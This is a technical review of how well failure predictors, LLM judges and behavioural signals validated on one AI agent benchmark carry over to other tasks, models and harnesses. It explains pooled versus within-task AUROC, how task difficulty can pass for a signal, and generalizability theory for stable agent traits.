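# When signals and review methods validated on one AI agent task carry over to others

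## What process signals and review methods are, and what carrying over means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop: it calls a tool, such as a file editor or a web browser, reads the result and chooses its next step. Evaluators usually test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic way of marking each attempt. The mark shows little beyond whether the attempt passed. To learn how it went, evaluators read the record of the attempt. There are far more records than anyone can read, so they also build tools that search them for signs of failure, success or misbehaviour. They have checked most of these tools on only one benchmark each, often one about fixing software bugs. Only further testing can show whether a tool that works there also works on customer service, web research or next year's model.

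### One run and its record

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that comes up most often in this field, consists of 500 real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. One of them, django-15863, concerns a number formatter that loses precision on decimal numbers, and the fix is one line long. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares two attempts at it. Both used SWE-agent, which is a harness (many authors say "scaffold" or "framework"), the software around a model that supplies its prompt, its tools and the loop it runs in. With Claude 4 Sonnet as its model, the agent took 37 actions to browse the code, reproduce the bug, make one edit, run several checks and submit. With GPT-4 it took 36 actions, in which it found the right file, edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests.

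The benchmark's own tests then determine whether each attempt counts as solved. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule that an attempt must pass every test the bug had caused to fail and break none that passed before. The Claude run passed and the GPT-4 run did not. This pass-or-fail result is the outcome label. The full record of messages, reasoning, tool calls and results is the trajectory, also called a transcript, trace or log.

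These two runs are almost equally long, but the number of syntax errors can distinguish them. Run length and the number of syntax errors are both process signals, meaning measurable features of how a run unfolds that someone might use to predict or explain its outcome, or to flag a behaviour.

A person could read these two trajectories in an afternoon. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, covers 6,390 runs at hacking exercises, many with transcripts as long as a novel. Labelling takes longer than reading. Annotators for TRAIL, a dataset of agent errors, needed about two hours per SWE-bench trajectory, according to Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) in *Counsel*. *MAADBench* (2026) divides this into 40 minutes for a first annotator and 20 for each of four checkers. Outcome labels need no annotator, but the runs cost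 money. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) put the cost of running a frontier model once through SWE-bench Verified at $715 to $935. An evaluator with a tool that works on one benchmark therefore has a strong reason to use it on the next without collecting new labels.

### What evaluators validate

The signal someone wants to reuse may be a single count, and run length is the usual example. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) studied three agents on two versions of SWE-bench and found that failed runs were longer on average for every combination of agent and version, by 12.6 to 82.5 percent.

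A trained predictor combines many features into one score or learns a score directly from the text. Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval feeds several hundred features (such as edits so far, errors seen and words in the tool feedback) into decision trees and ends a run once the trees predict success or failure with enough confidence. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead fine-tunes small language models to estimate the chance that a run will fail from the agent's three latest actions and their results. In both cases, someone must choose a threshold, the score above which the monitor acts.

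An LLM judge is a language model that grades a trajectory or its steps, usually with a written explanation. A scanner looks for one thing in many trajectories, using a fixed rule or a language model. Libraries such as Inspect Scout and Docent run scanners in bulk. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) builds a scanner that detects agents refusing to do hacking tasks. The first version searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", so it missed refusals worded differently. The second gave a language model four definitions, ranging from no refusal to a refusal that lasts the whole attempt, and reached an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, explained below) of 0.998 on 400 labelled samples.

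Those four definitions are an example of review criteria, the written questions or categories that a human or a judge applies. Kim and colleagues use a different set for failed repairs. They ask whether the agent opened the right file, read the right function, and edited the right function. Answering each question requires a correct patch to compare with.

People also carry findings from one setting to another. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude from 9,374 trajectories that the model matters more than the harness, because agents with the same model agree on far more tasks than agents with the same harness. A team that pays for a better model because of this finding is assuming it holds for the team's own tasks.

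### AUROC, precision and recall

Suppose an agent makes six runs. Three fail, after 60, 45 and 30 steps, and three succeed, after 40, 25 and 20. How well does the number of steps indicate failure?

One measure of a score is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failed run above a random successful one. Here, the failed run is longer in eight of the nine possible pairs of a failure and a success (the exception is 30 against 40), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The result depends on which runs are paired. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled AUROC, computed over runs of many tasks, can be far higher than within-task AUROC, computed over repeated runs of one task by one agent.

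AUROC involves no threshold. If a monitor flags every run of more than 35 steps, it flags three runs, two of which failed. Its precision (the share of flagged runs that failed) and recall (the share of failed runs that it flagged) are both two thirds. It also flags one in three successful runs, which matters a lot if flagged runs are stopped.

The 35-step threshold is the same in every row of the table, but the runs differ. In the middle row, every run takes twice as many steps. In the last row, the runs have their original lengths but there are ten times as many successes, so the base rate of failure (the share of examined runs that fail) is lower.

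| Runs | AUROC | Recall | Successful runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original six | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Every run twice as long | 0.89 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 |
| Ten times as many successes | 0.89 | 2 of 3 | 10 of 30 | 2 of 12 |

AUROC is the same in every row. The monitor is useless in the middle row because it flags everything, and in the last row five of every six alarms are false.

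### What "validated" usually means

Authors who call a signal validated generally mean that it agreed with outcome labels or human labels on one sample of tasks, models and harnesses. Medical statisticians have argued about this word for years, because doctors use prediction models outside the hospitals that supplied the data. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, call the term "ill defined, used inconsistently" and warn that readers take it for a seal of approval. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, call even a test on new patients at another hospital "only a snapshot", because patients and measurements differ between places and both change over time. All three reasons seem to apply to agents, probably more strongly, since new models arrive every few months and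 each harness records actions differently.

Annotators often disagree about the labels. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), they marked the step at which a failed run first went wrong, and two people working on the same trajectory chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of pairs. In 38.1 percent of pairs, their answers were more than 20 steps apart. A judge that matched one annotator 40 percent of the time would do about as well as a second annotator. Broad categories are easier to agree on. When a second author relabelled 100 failures in Kim and colleagues' study, chance-corrected agreement with the automatic rule was 0.80 for three broad classes and 0.68 for all six classes.

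A validation can also be partial. Pisupati and colleagues asked annotators to review only the steps that a judge had flagged, which took 20 to 30 minutes per trajectory, far less than labelling from scratch. This method measures the judges' precision but not how many errors they all missed.

### Four claims about a new task

"The signal carries over" can mean at least four things, and a signal may pass on some of them and fail on others.

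The least demanding form of carrying over is that a signal still points in the same direction, so that if longer runs fail more often on one task, they also do on another. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) collects 1,000 trajectories from four benchmarks. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on HotpotQA and GAIA, where agents look up information, and on τ²-bench, where they use tools on a customer's behalf. They were not longer on BFCL, a test of function calling. The proposed explanation is that BFCL ends the interaction as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so a struggling agent can't keep going. Length is also a weak signal on *DeployBench* (2026), whose agents install research software, but that evidence compares averages between models and is less informative about whether a given model's failed runs are longer than its successful ones.

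A stronger claim is that the signal ranks runs as well as before, and a still stronger one is that the same threshold produces the same error rate. StopLoss shows that the first can hold without the second. Liang and colleagues set the monitor's threshold to stop at most 5 percent of successful runs on SWE-rebench, a collection of repair tasks, and then kept it fixed. They tested the monitor on agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. At the first check, AUROC was 0.642 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.645 on part of SWE-bench Pro, a costlier set of repair tasks. Yet the same threshold stopped 1.0 percent of successful runs on Verified and 27.8 percent on Pro.

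Medicine has the same pattern. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery. Between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, showed no steady decline. But observed mortality fell from 4.1 to 2.8 percent while the average prediction rose from 5.6 to 7.6 percent. They report that a change of place or time typically worsens calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk, more than it worsens ranking.

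Then there is the claim that acting on the signal still helps. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that interrupts an agent when it predicts failure, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Let *p* be the share of runs that fail without the critic, *r* the share of those that it rescues, and *d* the share of would-be successes that it ruins. Then

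change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*.

In a pilot on ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, the agent failed 89 percent of the time, with *r* about 12 percent and *d* about 56 percent. The formula gives a gain of 4 to 5 points. With the same *r* and *d* on tasks that the agent fails half the time, it gives a loss of 22 points. The measured results vary just as widely. The critic had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks from HotpotQA and GAIA, but even in the best of four variants it lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score on HotpotQA by about 26 points. The critic left GLM-4.7's score on HotpotQA unchanged and raised Qwen-3-8B's score on the full ALFWorld test by 2.8 points.

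A later claim can hold even when the one before it fails. On SWE-bench Pro, StopLoss overshot its error target more than fivefold but cut the cost per solved task by 24.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent on Verified, where it met its target. Whether the Pro result counts as a success depends on what a lost solution is worth to the person running the agent.

### Kinds of change

The smallest change is to new tasks from the same benchmark. Vasudev and colleagues tested this by training their critic on 158 tasks and evaluating it on 21 others. A larger change is to a new benchmark in the same task family. StopLoss, for example, moves from SWE-rebench to SWE-bench Verified, which has different bugs and projects but still involves repairing Python code. The task family itself can also change, as when a critic trained on question answering was applied to ALFWorld. Not all simple features carry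 over across task types. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) found 179 behavioural features that were reproducible for the same model on the same task, and 118 of them also held across task types.

The agent can change while the tasks stay the same. Liang and colleagues trained StopLoss on runs by GPT models and also tested it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same harness. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped none of Claude's 99 failing runs, even though they had reset the threshold using Claude's successful runs. Shi and colleagues test EarlyEval by holding out one agent at a time. Each agent is a model together with its harness, so the held-out agent may have a new model, a new harness, or both. Judges and LLM scanners used for review also contain a model, and Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole setup again whenever that model changes.

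In existing data these changes tend to occur together. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large public collection of agent runs, used a task-specific harness for nearly every benchmark and added a general one for only three. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) counts 29,923 runs from that project, by 54 models in 13 harnesses on nine benchmarks. Only nine of the models appear on every benchmark, and many combinations are missing because runs are expensive. So when a signal fails on a new benchmark, it is often hard to tell whether the tasks or the harness caused the failure. BFCL's rule for ending a conversation is one case where the cause could be identified.

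## How task difficulty can look like a signal

Differences between tasks can mislead an evaluator even when the benchmark, the model and the harness stay the same. Agents fail more often on hard tasks, and they also tend to hit more errors and take more steps on them. Any measure of that behaviour will therefore correlate with failure across tasks, whether or not it separates a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task. How well such a signal predicts failure depends on the benchmark's mix of easy and hard tasks, which will be different in the next benchmark.

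### Failed runs are longer, except on the same task

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* compares the lengths of an agent's failed and successful runs across a whole benchmark and finds that failed runs are longer. Mehtiyev and Assunção repeated this comparison for 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found the same result for every agent, with failed runs 14.0 to 111.9 percent longer on average. But each agent attempted each task only once, so its failures and successes came from different tasks.

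They then compared runs on the same task. On 416 of the 500 tasks, some agents succeeded and others failed. In this comparison the finding reversed, with successful runs averaging 44.0 steps and failed ones 39.6. The successes were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63 percent).

A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a careful agent takes 30 steps on easy tasks and 50 on hard ones, while a hasty agent takes 25 and 45. Both solve all the easy tasks, but only the careful agent solves any of the hard ones, and it solves just some of them. On average, each agent takes more steps when it fails than when it succeeds, because it fails only on hard tasks. But on the hard tasks that the careful agent solves, its successful run takes 50 steps and the hasty agent's failed run takes 45.

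This explanation only works if runs tend to be longer on harder tasks, and in the real data they do. All 19 agents tended to take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved, although the strength of the link varied a lot (rank correlations between a task's solve rate and run length ranged from −0.13 to −0.57).

The same-task comparison has its own weakness, because the runs come from different agents. Most successes come from the better agents, which may take more steps on every task. So someone watching one agent on one task can't use either comparison to judge whether a long run is a bad sign. That requires repeated runs by the same agent on the same task.

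### How pooled AUROC divides into pairs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues assembled several datasets of repeated runs. They call one model working on one task a unit. The failed run and the successful run in an AUROC pair come either from the same unit or from different units. If *w* is the fraction of pairs that come from the same unit, then

pooled AUROC = *w* × within-task AUROC + (1 − *w*) × cross-unit AUROC.

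*w* is the sum, over all units, of each unit's number of failures times its number of successes, divided by the total number of failures times the total number of successes. A unit with only failures or only successes adds nothing to the sum.

The worked example uses two tasks from the Django project. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving django-10914 nine times and django-10973 once. A predictor could ignore what happens in each run and score it by its task's failure rate, 0.1 for django-10914 and 0.9 for django-10973. Pairing each of the ten failures with each of the ten successes gives 100 pairs.

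| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Ranking | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| django-10973 (hard) | django-10914 (easy) | 9 × 9 = 81 | Correct | 81 |
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 1 × 9 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Tied | 4.5 |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 1 × 1 = 1 | Wrong | 0 |

The credit adds up to 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.900. The 18 same-task pairs are all ties, so the within-task AUROC is 0.500. In the formula, *w* is 0.18 and the cross-unit AUROC is 81/82, or 0.988.

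The score of 0.900 comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two tasks. If the agent had solved each task five times out of ten, the same method would have given all 20 runs the same score, and its pooled AUROC would have been 0.5. A predictor like this could therefore score well on one benchmark and close to chance on another because the second one's tasks are more alike in difficulty.

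With more tasks, *w* becomes tiny. Same-unit pairs make up between 0.0034 and 0.16 percent of all pairs in the datasets for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report the figure. Even at 0.16 percent, a monitor that improved from guessing to perfect ranking on same-unit pairs, with no change on other pairs, would raise its pooled AUROC by only about 0.0008.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, derives the same split for the reasoning that language models write out when solving maths problems. If a dataset has only one attempt per problem, *w* is zero. Pooled AUROC then includes no comparison between two attempts at the same problem, so no amount of such data can show that a signal distinguishes them. Each agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data has only one run per task, so this limit applies to any monitor validated on one of those agents.

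### Predictors that never look at the run

To test how well a predictor can do from task difficulty alone, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a "difficulty oracle", which scores a run by how often the same model failed in its other attempts at the same task. They compared it with predictors that use features of the run itself, such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools in the first few turns. They tested these predictors only on tasks absent from the training data.

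| Dataset | Runs | Tasks | Models | Oracle, pooled | Early predictors, pooled | Early predictors, within task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 0.945 | 0.64–0.69 | 0.52–0.54 |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 0.974 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.49–0.50 |
| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 0.894 | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.54 |

The first two datasets contain software repair tasks, and LiveClawBench contains assistant tasks from ten domains. The oracle has by far the highest pooled value in every row. Within a task, its value is at most 0.5 because all runs of a unit share one failure rate. Published failure predictors have reported pooled values of 0.85 to 0.94, and the oracle matches or exceeds these without using any of the run's content.

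The oracle isn't available for a task that no agent has tried, but simpler clues to difficulty also help predict outcomes. The bug report's text and the repository's name gave a pooled AUROC of about 0.6 on the two repair datasets. On LiveClawBench, the benchmark makers' difficulty and domain labels for each task gave 0.826, higher than any of the early predictors. A team choosing between monitors by pooled AUROC would therefore pick a lookup of task labels over a monitor that reads the run. Predicting only from which of the 17 models was acting gave 0.568, which suggests that differences between tasks matter much more here than differences between models.

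Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found this pattern outside software, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. The failure rate of a unit's other runs gave a median pooled AUROC of 0.855 across 18 combinations of domain, model and agent configuration.

Bulut found much the same for mathematical reasoning, in 192,315 solutions that the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote to 91,573 problems. Scoring a solution by whether the model's other attempts at that problem were right gave an AUROC of 0.873, even though most problems had only one other attempt. Earlier papers had reported 0.79 to 0.95 for probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations to predict whether its answer will be correct. Bulut rebuilt one that makes its prediction after the model has written only four tokens (word fragments) of its solution. Its AUROC was 0.849 when solutions to all problems were pooled, close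 to the published figure, but 0.496, about chance, when solutions were compared only with others to the same problem. Four tokens contain hardly any of the solution, so the probe's predictions were presumably based on the problem.

### Published monitors, tested again

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested monitors built by other groups, to check whether the predictors in the table were just too simple. One was Shi and colleagues' EarlyEval, which they ran with its released features on the SWE-rebench data. Its predictions before the agent had done anything reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72, but their within-task AUROC was exactly 0.500 because all attempts at a task look identical at that point. Across 14 variants, the within-task figure was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and 0.45 to 0.52 through the fifth. Even at the end of the run it stayed below 0.58, while the pooled figure rose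 to 0.77.

The predictor Automata represents a run as a path through a small set of states. Its reported pooled AUROC on complete SWE-agent runs was 0.799. No code was available, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and got 0.806, which suggests that their version is faithful. When given only the first turn of a run, the rebuilt version scored 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within task.

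The rebuilt Automata also exposed an error in how people choose when to predict. The original evaluation looked at runs when they were, for example, 25 percent complete. A live monitor can't identify that point, because the run's final length isn't known yet. The cut-off also reveals the final length, since a quarter of a long run is longer than a quarter of a short one. Automata scored 0.630 at the 25 percent mark, where final length alone scored 0.614. With a cut-off at a fixed number of turns, which gave it about as much of each run, Automata scored 0.566.

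A run's early text also may not show all the information the model has. For two open models with ten attempts at each of 500 SWE-bench tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the exact tokens and trained probes on the activations after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other. The repository could be identified almost perfectly from the same activations. For the first model, the data rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weak signal such as 0.53.

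In this experiment, a predictor that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the probes at all four points. Its within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, so early run length barely predicted the outcome when the model and task were held fixed.

Most of these monitors were trained on runs from many tasks mixed together, which rewards them for picking up difficulty. A monitor trained only on differences between attempts at the same task might do better. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continue or Restart?* on 147,002 software repair runs. Their study shares an author and the SWE-rebench runs with the earlier one, so it is not a fully independent check, but the other 79,928 runs are new. They fine-tuned a small language model on matched pairs, each with one success and one failure on the same task. After 20,000 tokens of a run, the model's within-task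 AUROC was 0.50 (95 percent interval 0.48 to 0.51). A simpler statistical model that also learned only from same-task differences did no better.

By that point, 88 percent of the SWE-rebench runs still going had run a test and 33 percent had edited code. Apparently those actions did not yet distinguish the attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. A larger monitor might detect a difference that this one missed, since this one had only 0.6 billion parameters and read at most 4,096 tokens at a time.

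### Later in the run, and with weaker agents

The within-task signal grows as runs go on. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues followed 63,657 SWE-agent runs that all lasted at least ten turns, so that runs dropping out could not distort the comparison. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, and was 0.653 on the smaller set of runs that reached 20 turns. The rise is slower in the SWE-rebench data, where Srinivasan and colleagues measured 0.54 after 40,000 tokens and 0.56 after 60,000. Only 23 percent of the runs were still going at 60,000 tokens, so stopping runs early at that point would save much less.

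At the end of each run, Srinivasan and colleagues checked how many of the places changed by the correct patch had also been changed by the agent. Even though this measure uses the answer key, its within-task AUROC was only 0.62.

Failures tend to be easier to detect in weaker agents. Among the 17 models on LiveClawBench, within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (rank correlation −0.66). It was 0.832 for the weakest model but 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The single-model figures are rough because all 17 models together have only 1,000 same-unit pairs, but the SWE-agent data show the same pattern. After ten turns, AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest Llama 3 model and 0.569 for the largest. Models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If it is, a monitor validated on last year's agents will probably do worse on this year's.

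### How good a monitor must be before stopping pays

Even a monitor that only recognises hard tasks can be useful. It may be enough for EarlyEval's purpose of estimating benchmark scores more cheaply. It can also help someone choose which tasks to attempt in order to solve as many as possible on a fixed budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying recorded runs of one of the two open models. With a budget of two million tokens, a policy that chose tasks partly by how often the other model had solved them completed 162 tasks on average, compared with 53 when tasks were taken in turn. The policy was given each task's average token use in advance, which a real user would not have.

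Stopping runs early was much harder to justify. When the task-choosing policy for the other model also used the rebuilt Automata to stop runs at the fifth turn, it solved slightly fewer tasks at every budget, though the difference was too small to rule out chance. When simulated monitors of known quality replaced Automata, stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and about 0.93 with five million. The real monitors had reached 0.50 to 0.55 at such early points.

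The range from 0.84 to 0.93 applies to one model, 250 tasks and two budgets, and shouldn't serve as a general standard. On the SWE-rebench runs, even a perfect monitor helped only at a budget of 25 million tokens, not at two to ten million. A policy that already picks promising tasks probably leaves few failing runs to stop when the token budget is small.

A policy that stops a run can also restart it, and the new attempt might succeed. Srinivasan and colleagues gave each task at most 75,000 tokens, and at 20,000 tokens their policy abandoned the runs with below-median scores and began again. With SWE-agent as the harness, this solved 1.98 percentage points more than restarting the same number of runs at random. Of that gain, 1.75 points came from which tasks the policy restarted and only about 0.24 from which attempts it chose within a task, so the gain is little evidence that the scores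 could pick out bad runs. Letting every run continue solved 28.7 percent, against 20.7 percent with the policy's restarts, and cost less. Continuing solved more and cost less in 216 of the 224 combinations of dataset, budget, threshold and policy that they tried.

These restarts threw away all earlier work. Another system, FailFast–RestartSmart, described by Srinivasan and colleagues, keeps the edits from an abandoned run. With one model, it raised the solve rate from 66.6 to 71.8 percent, while restarting from scratch gave 66.8 percent. Its monitor learned partly from test results during the run. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, the monitor raises no alarm in the first 20 steps, which fits the finding that the signal arrives late.

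### Does searching before editing predict success?

Task difficulty can distort signals based on what the agent does, just as it distorts run length. Thakur (2026), in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, analysed runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and at first found that agents that searched the code before their first edit did clearly better. These are the success rates for three models in SWE-agent.

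| Model | Searched first | Edited first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 18% |

When Thakur compared only tasks of similar difficulty, the advantage shrank to one or two points. Within a single model and difficulty tier, the differences were one to three points and went in either direction. Thakur's explanation is that tasks where searching is the obvious first move also tend to be easier. Difficulty tiers are a coarse control, and Thakur acknowledges that comparing runs on the same task would be better.

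Mehtiyev and Assunção seem to find the opposite. In their data, agents that make their first edit later on average solve more tasks (rank correlation +0.68), and agents that spend more of their first ten steps editing solve fewer (−0.78). Task difficulty can't explain this, because all the agents faced essentially the same 500 tasks.

But each of these correlations has only 19 data points, one per agent. At the extremes, Claude Opus 4.5 first edits at about the ninth step and solves nearly four in five tasks, while Claude 3 Opus, a much older model, edits immediately and solves 15 percent. The two models differ in almost every respect, and reading before editing may be one more thing that better models do. The correlations are evidence that, among agents like these, those that read first tend to be stronger. They don't show that a given agent is more likely to fail in the runs where it edits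 early, or that forcing it to wait would help.

Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent started tasks in much the same way regardless of the size of the fix required, and that Claude 3 Opus edited at once on every task. They suggest that a monitor could flag unpromising runs by detecting early edits, but such a monitor would flag all of Claude 3 Opus's runs, including the ones that succeed.

*IDE-Bench* (2026) also infers too much from a comparison of 15 models. Models that averaged at least eight tool calls before the first edit succeeded in 60.2 percent of runs, while those that averaged fewer than four succeeded in 6.9 percent. The paper concludes that prompts should require agents to read and search before editing. But DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 9.3 calls before the first edit and succeeded in 32.8 percent of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 8.7 and succeeded in 75.5 percent.

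The habit is hard to test within each agent because it varies so little between runs. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to test it for 126 combinations of model and harness on SWE-bench Verified. They could use only 40, mostly because in the others nearly every run explored before its first edit or nearly none did. They also compared runs across different tasks, so they did not control for task difficulty.

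The most direct evidence comes from *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which 13 models attempted 84 tasks in the game editor Roblox Studio, 16 times each. For many of the tasks, the researchers had a list of the objects that a correct solution touches. They measured what share of these objects each run inspected before changing them, and compared runs while holding the task and the model fixed. Runs that inspected all the listed objects first passed more often than runs that inspected none, by 13.4 percentage points on tasks that change the game scene and 9.8 points on tasks that only involve writing scripts. The intervals are wide (1.2 to 25.7 and 3.6 to 16.0 points) because the analysis covers only 24 scene tasks and 13 script tasks. The association also held in a stricter analysis that compared only the 16 attempts by the same model at the same task, though somewhat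 more weakly on the script tasks.

Turkel and colleagues also tried counting the objects that a run inspected before its first change, which is closer to what Mehtiyev and Assunção measured. On scene tasks, the count predicted success almost as well as the share of listed objects. On script tasks, its effect was not statistically significant, and it added little once they took the listed objects into account. So inspecting objects first does seem to go along with success within one agent and task, at least in this editor. But on script tasks it mattered which objects the agent inspected, and Thakur's distinction between searching first and editing first would not capture that.

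A signal doesn't always hold up when repeated runs of the same task are compared. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to make programs faster, runs that linked changes at several layers of a program reached a 1.25-fold speed-up 39.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.9 percent for other runs. But when each model's three runs on the same task were compared only with each other, the effects of this feature and three others were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Three runs may be too few to detect a modest effect, whereas Turkel and colleagues had 16.

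However, their measure is harder to apply to new tasks. An evaluator can count searches on any benchmark, but the list of objects comes from a reference solution, and someone has to supply a new solution for every task.

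## Which features of behaviour stay stable across tasks, models and harnesses

An evaluator can measure many features of a run on any benchmark without a reference solution, such as how much of the run the agent spends planning, how often it repeats a command or how varied its wording is. Such a feature can be stable in two ways. It may characterise the model, so that a model that plans a lot when fixing bugs also plans a lot when browsing websites. Or it may keep the same relation to success, so that runs with more planning go better on both kinds of task. A feature needs a stable relation to success to serve as a warning sign, but the largest study of stable features focused mainly on those that characterise models.

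### Separating the model from the task and the harness

That study, *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* by Haokai Zhao and colleagues, started with 345,667 trajectories from 21 benchmarks. The researchers discarded unusable records and models that appeared on only one type of task, then kept at most 30 trajectories from each combination of model, task type and harness. This left 27,803 trajectories from 80 models in 50 harnesses. The 12 task types include software engineering, dialogue, web browsing and office work.

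Each run is represented by 318 features, 211 of which describe actions. A language model labelled passages in every step with one of ten kinds of behaviour, such as planning, retrieval or reflection. The action features record how often each kind occurs, when in the run it occurs, and which kinds occur together or follow one another. The other 107 describe wording and come from LIWC-22, a dictionary program that reports what percentage of a text's words fall into categories such as pronouns, negations and polite expressions.

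The study chooses among these features using generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for psychological measurement. The theory distinguishes the object of measurement, which is what the researcher wants to know about, from the facets, which are the conditions that vary between measurements. Here the object is the model, and the facets are tasks, harnesses and repeated runs. The same thing can be the object in one study and a facet in another. In *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), the object is a task paired with a transcript, and the language model that scores it is one of the facets.

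The theory divides the variation in a measurement into parts. Leaving harnesses aside, let *M* be the variance between models, *I* the variance that arises because models respond differently to different tasks, and *E* the variance between repeated runs. If every model makes *n* runs on each of *t* tasks, the share of variance in the models' averages that reflects lasting differences between models is

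generalizability coefficient = *M* / (*M* + *I*/*t* + *E*/(*t* × *n*)).

Suppose *M* is 1, *I* is 3 and *E* is 8. With 100 runs per model, the coefficient is 0.25 if all the runs are on one task and 0.72 if they are split evenly across ten tasks. More runs on the same task reduce only the part due to *E*, so a feature can look very reliable on one benchmark and still rank models differently on another.

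*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) states the general rule that averaging within a study reduces only the variation from what the study samples, such as items, prompt wordings and repetitions. Reducing the effect of a choice the study holds fixed requires averaging over studies that chose differently. A study that uses one harness therefore can't average out that harness's effect, however many runs it includes.

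Evidence from success scores also favours more variety in benchmarks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimated how much of the variance in agents' scores came from benchmarks, tasks, models and harnesses. Leaving out one model at a time hardly changed the results, but leaving out an informative benchmark changed them more. The paper therefore recommends putting resources into better benchmarks, repeated tasks and overlap between harnesses once the sample of models is reasonably diverse.

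Zhao and colleagues had to work with whatever combinations other people had run. They therefore began by estimating, for each feature,

value = overall mean + task effect + harness effect + model effect + remainder.

They then subtracted the task and harness effects from every run and added back the average of those effects to keep the overall mean unchanged. If agents in one harness state plans in ten percentage points more of their steps than agents elsewhere, the adjustment removes those ten points. The equation must also include the model effect, because otherwise, if one verbose model accounted for most of the runs in a harness, its verbosity would count as an effect of the harness. Statisticians call this equation a mixed-effects model because it treats the task and harness effects as fixed quantities and the model effects as random draws from a distribution.

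The adjustment assumes a harness shifts every model by the same amount. If a harness makes one model plan more and another plan less, the average shift may be zero, and the adjustment then leaves both changes in the data.

### Three filters

Each feature then had to pass three tests. The stability test checks whether a model's average on a task type depends on a few unusual runs. For every combination of model and task type with at least five runs, the researchers split the runs randomly into halves and averaged the feature over each half. They then computed the correlation *r* between the two sets of averages and, because each half contains only half the data, corrected it to 2*r*/(1 + *r*). They did this for ten random splits. The cut-off for the corrected value was 0.7, a conventional minimum for reliability, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.54.

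The consistency test correlates the models' averages on one task type with their averages on another, for every pair of types with at least four models in common, and takes the mean of these correlations. The cut-off is 0.3 because correlations between people's behaviour in different situations rarely exceed that.

Finally, the discriminability test measures how much models differ, using the intraclass correlation (ICC):

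ICC = variance between models / (variance between models + variance between runs of the same model).

| Test | Cut-off | Features left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 318 |
| Stability across halves of the runs | 0.7 | 179 |
| Consistency across task types | 0.3 | 118 |
| Discriminability between models (ICC) | 0.10 | 79 |

The last two cut-offs are low. With a correlation of 0.3, models' positions on one task type account for only 9 percent of the variation in their positions on another. With an ICC of 0.10, 90 percent of the variation is between runs of the same model. Many of the 79 features are well above both cut-offs. Use of the word "we" has a cross-task correlation of 0.71 and an ICC of 0.49. For the share of behaviour spent on planning, the figures are 0.52 and 0.24. The share spent on retrieval only just passes, with 0.31 and 0.11.

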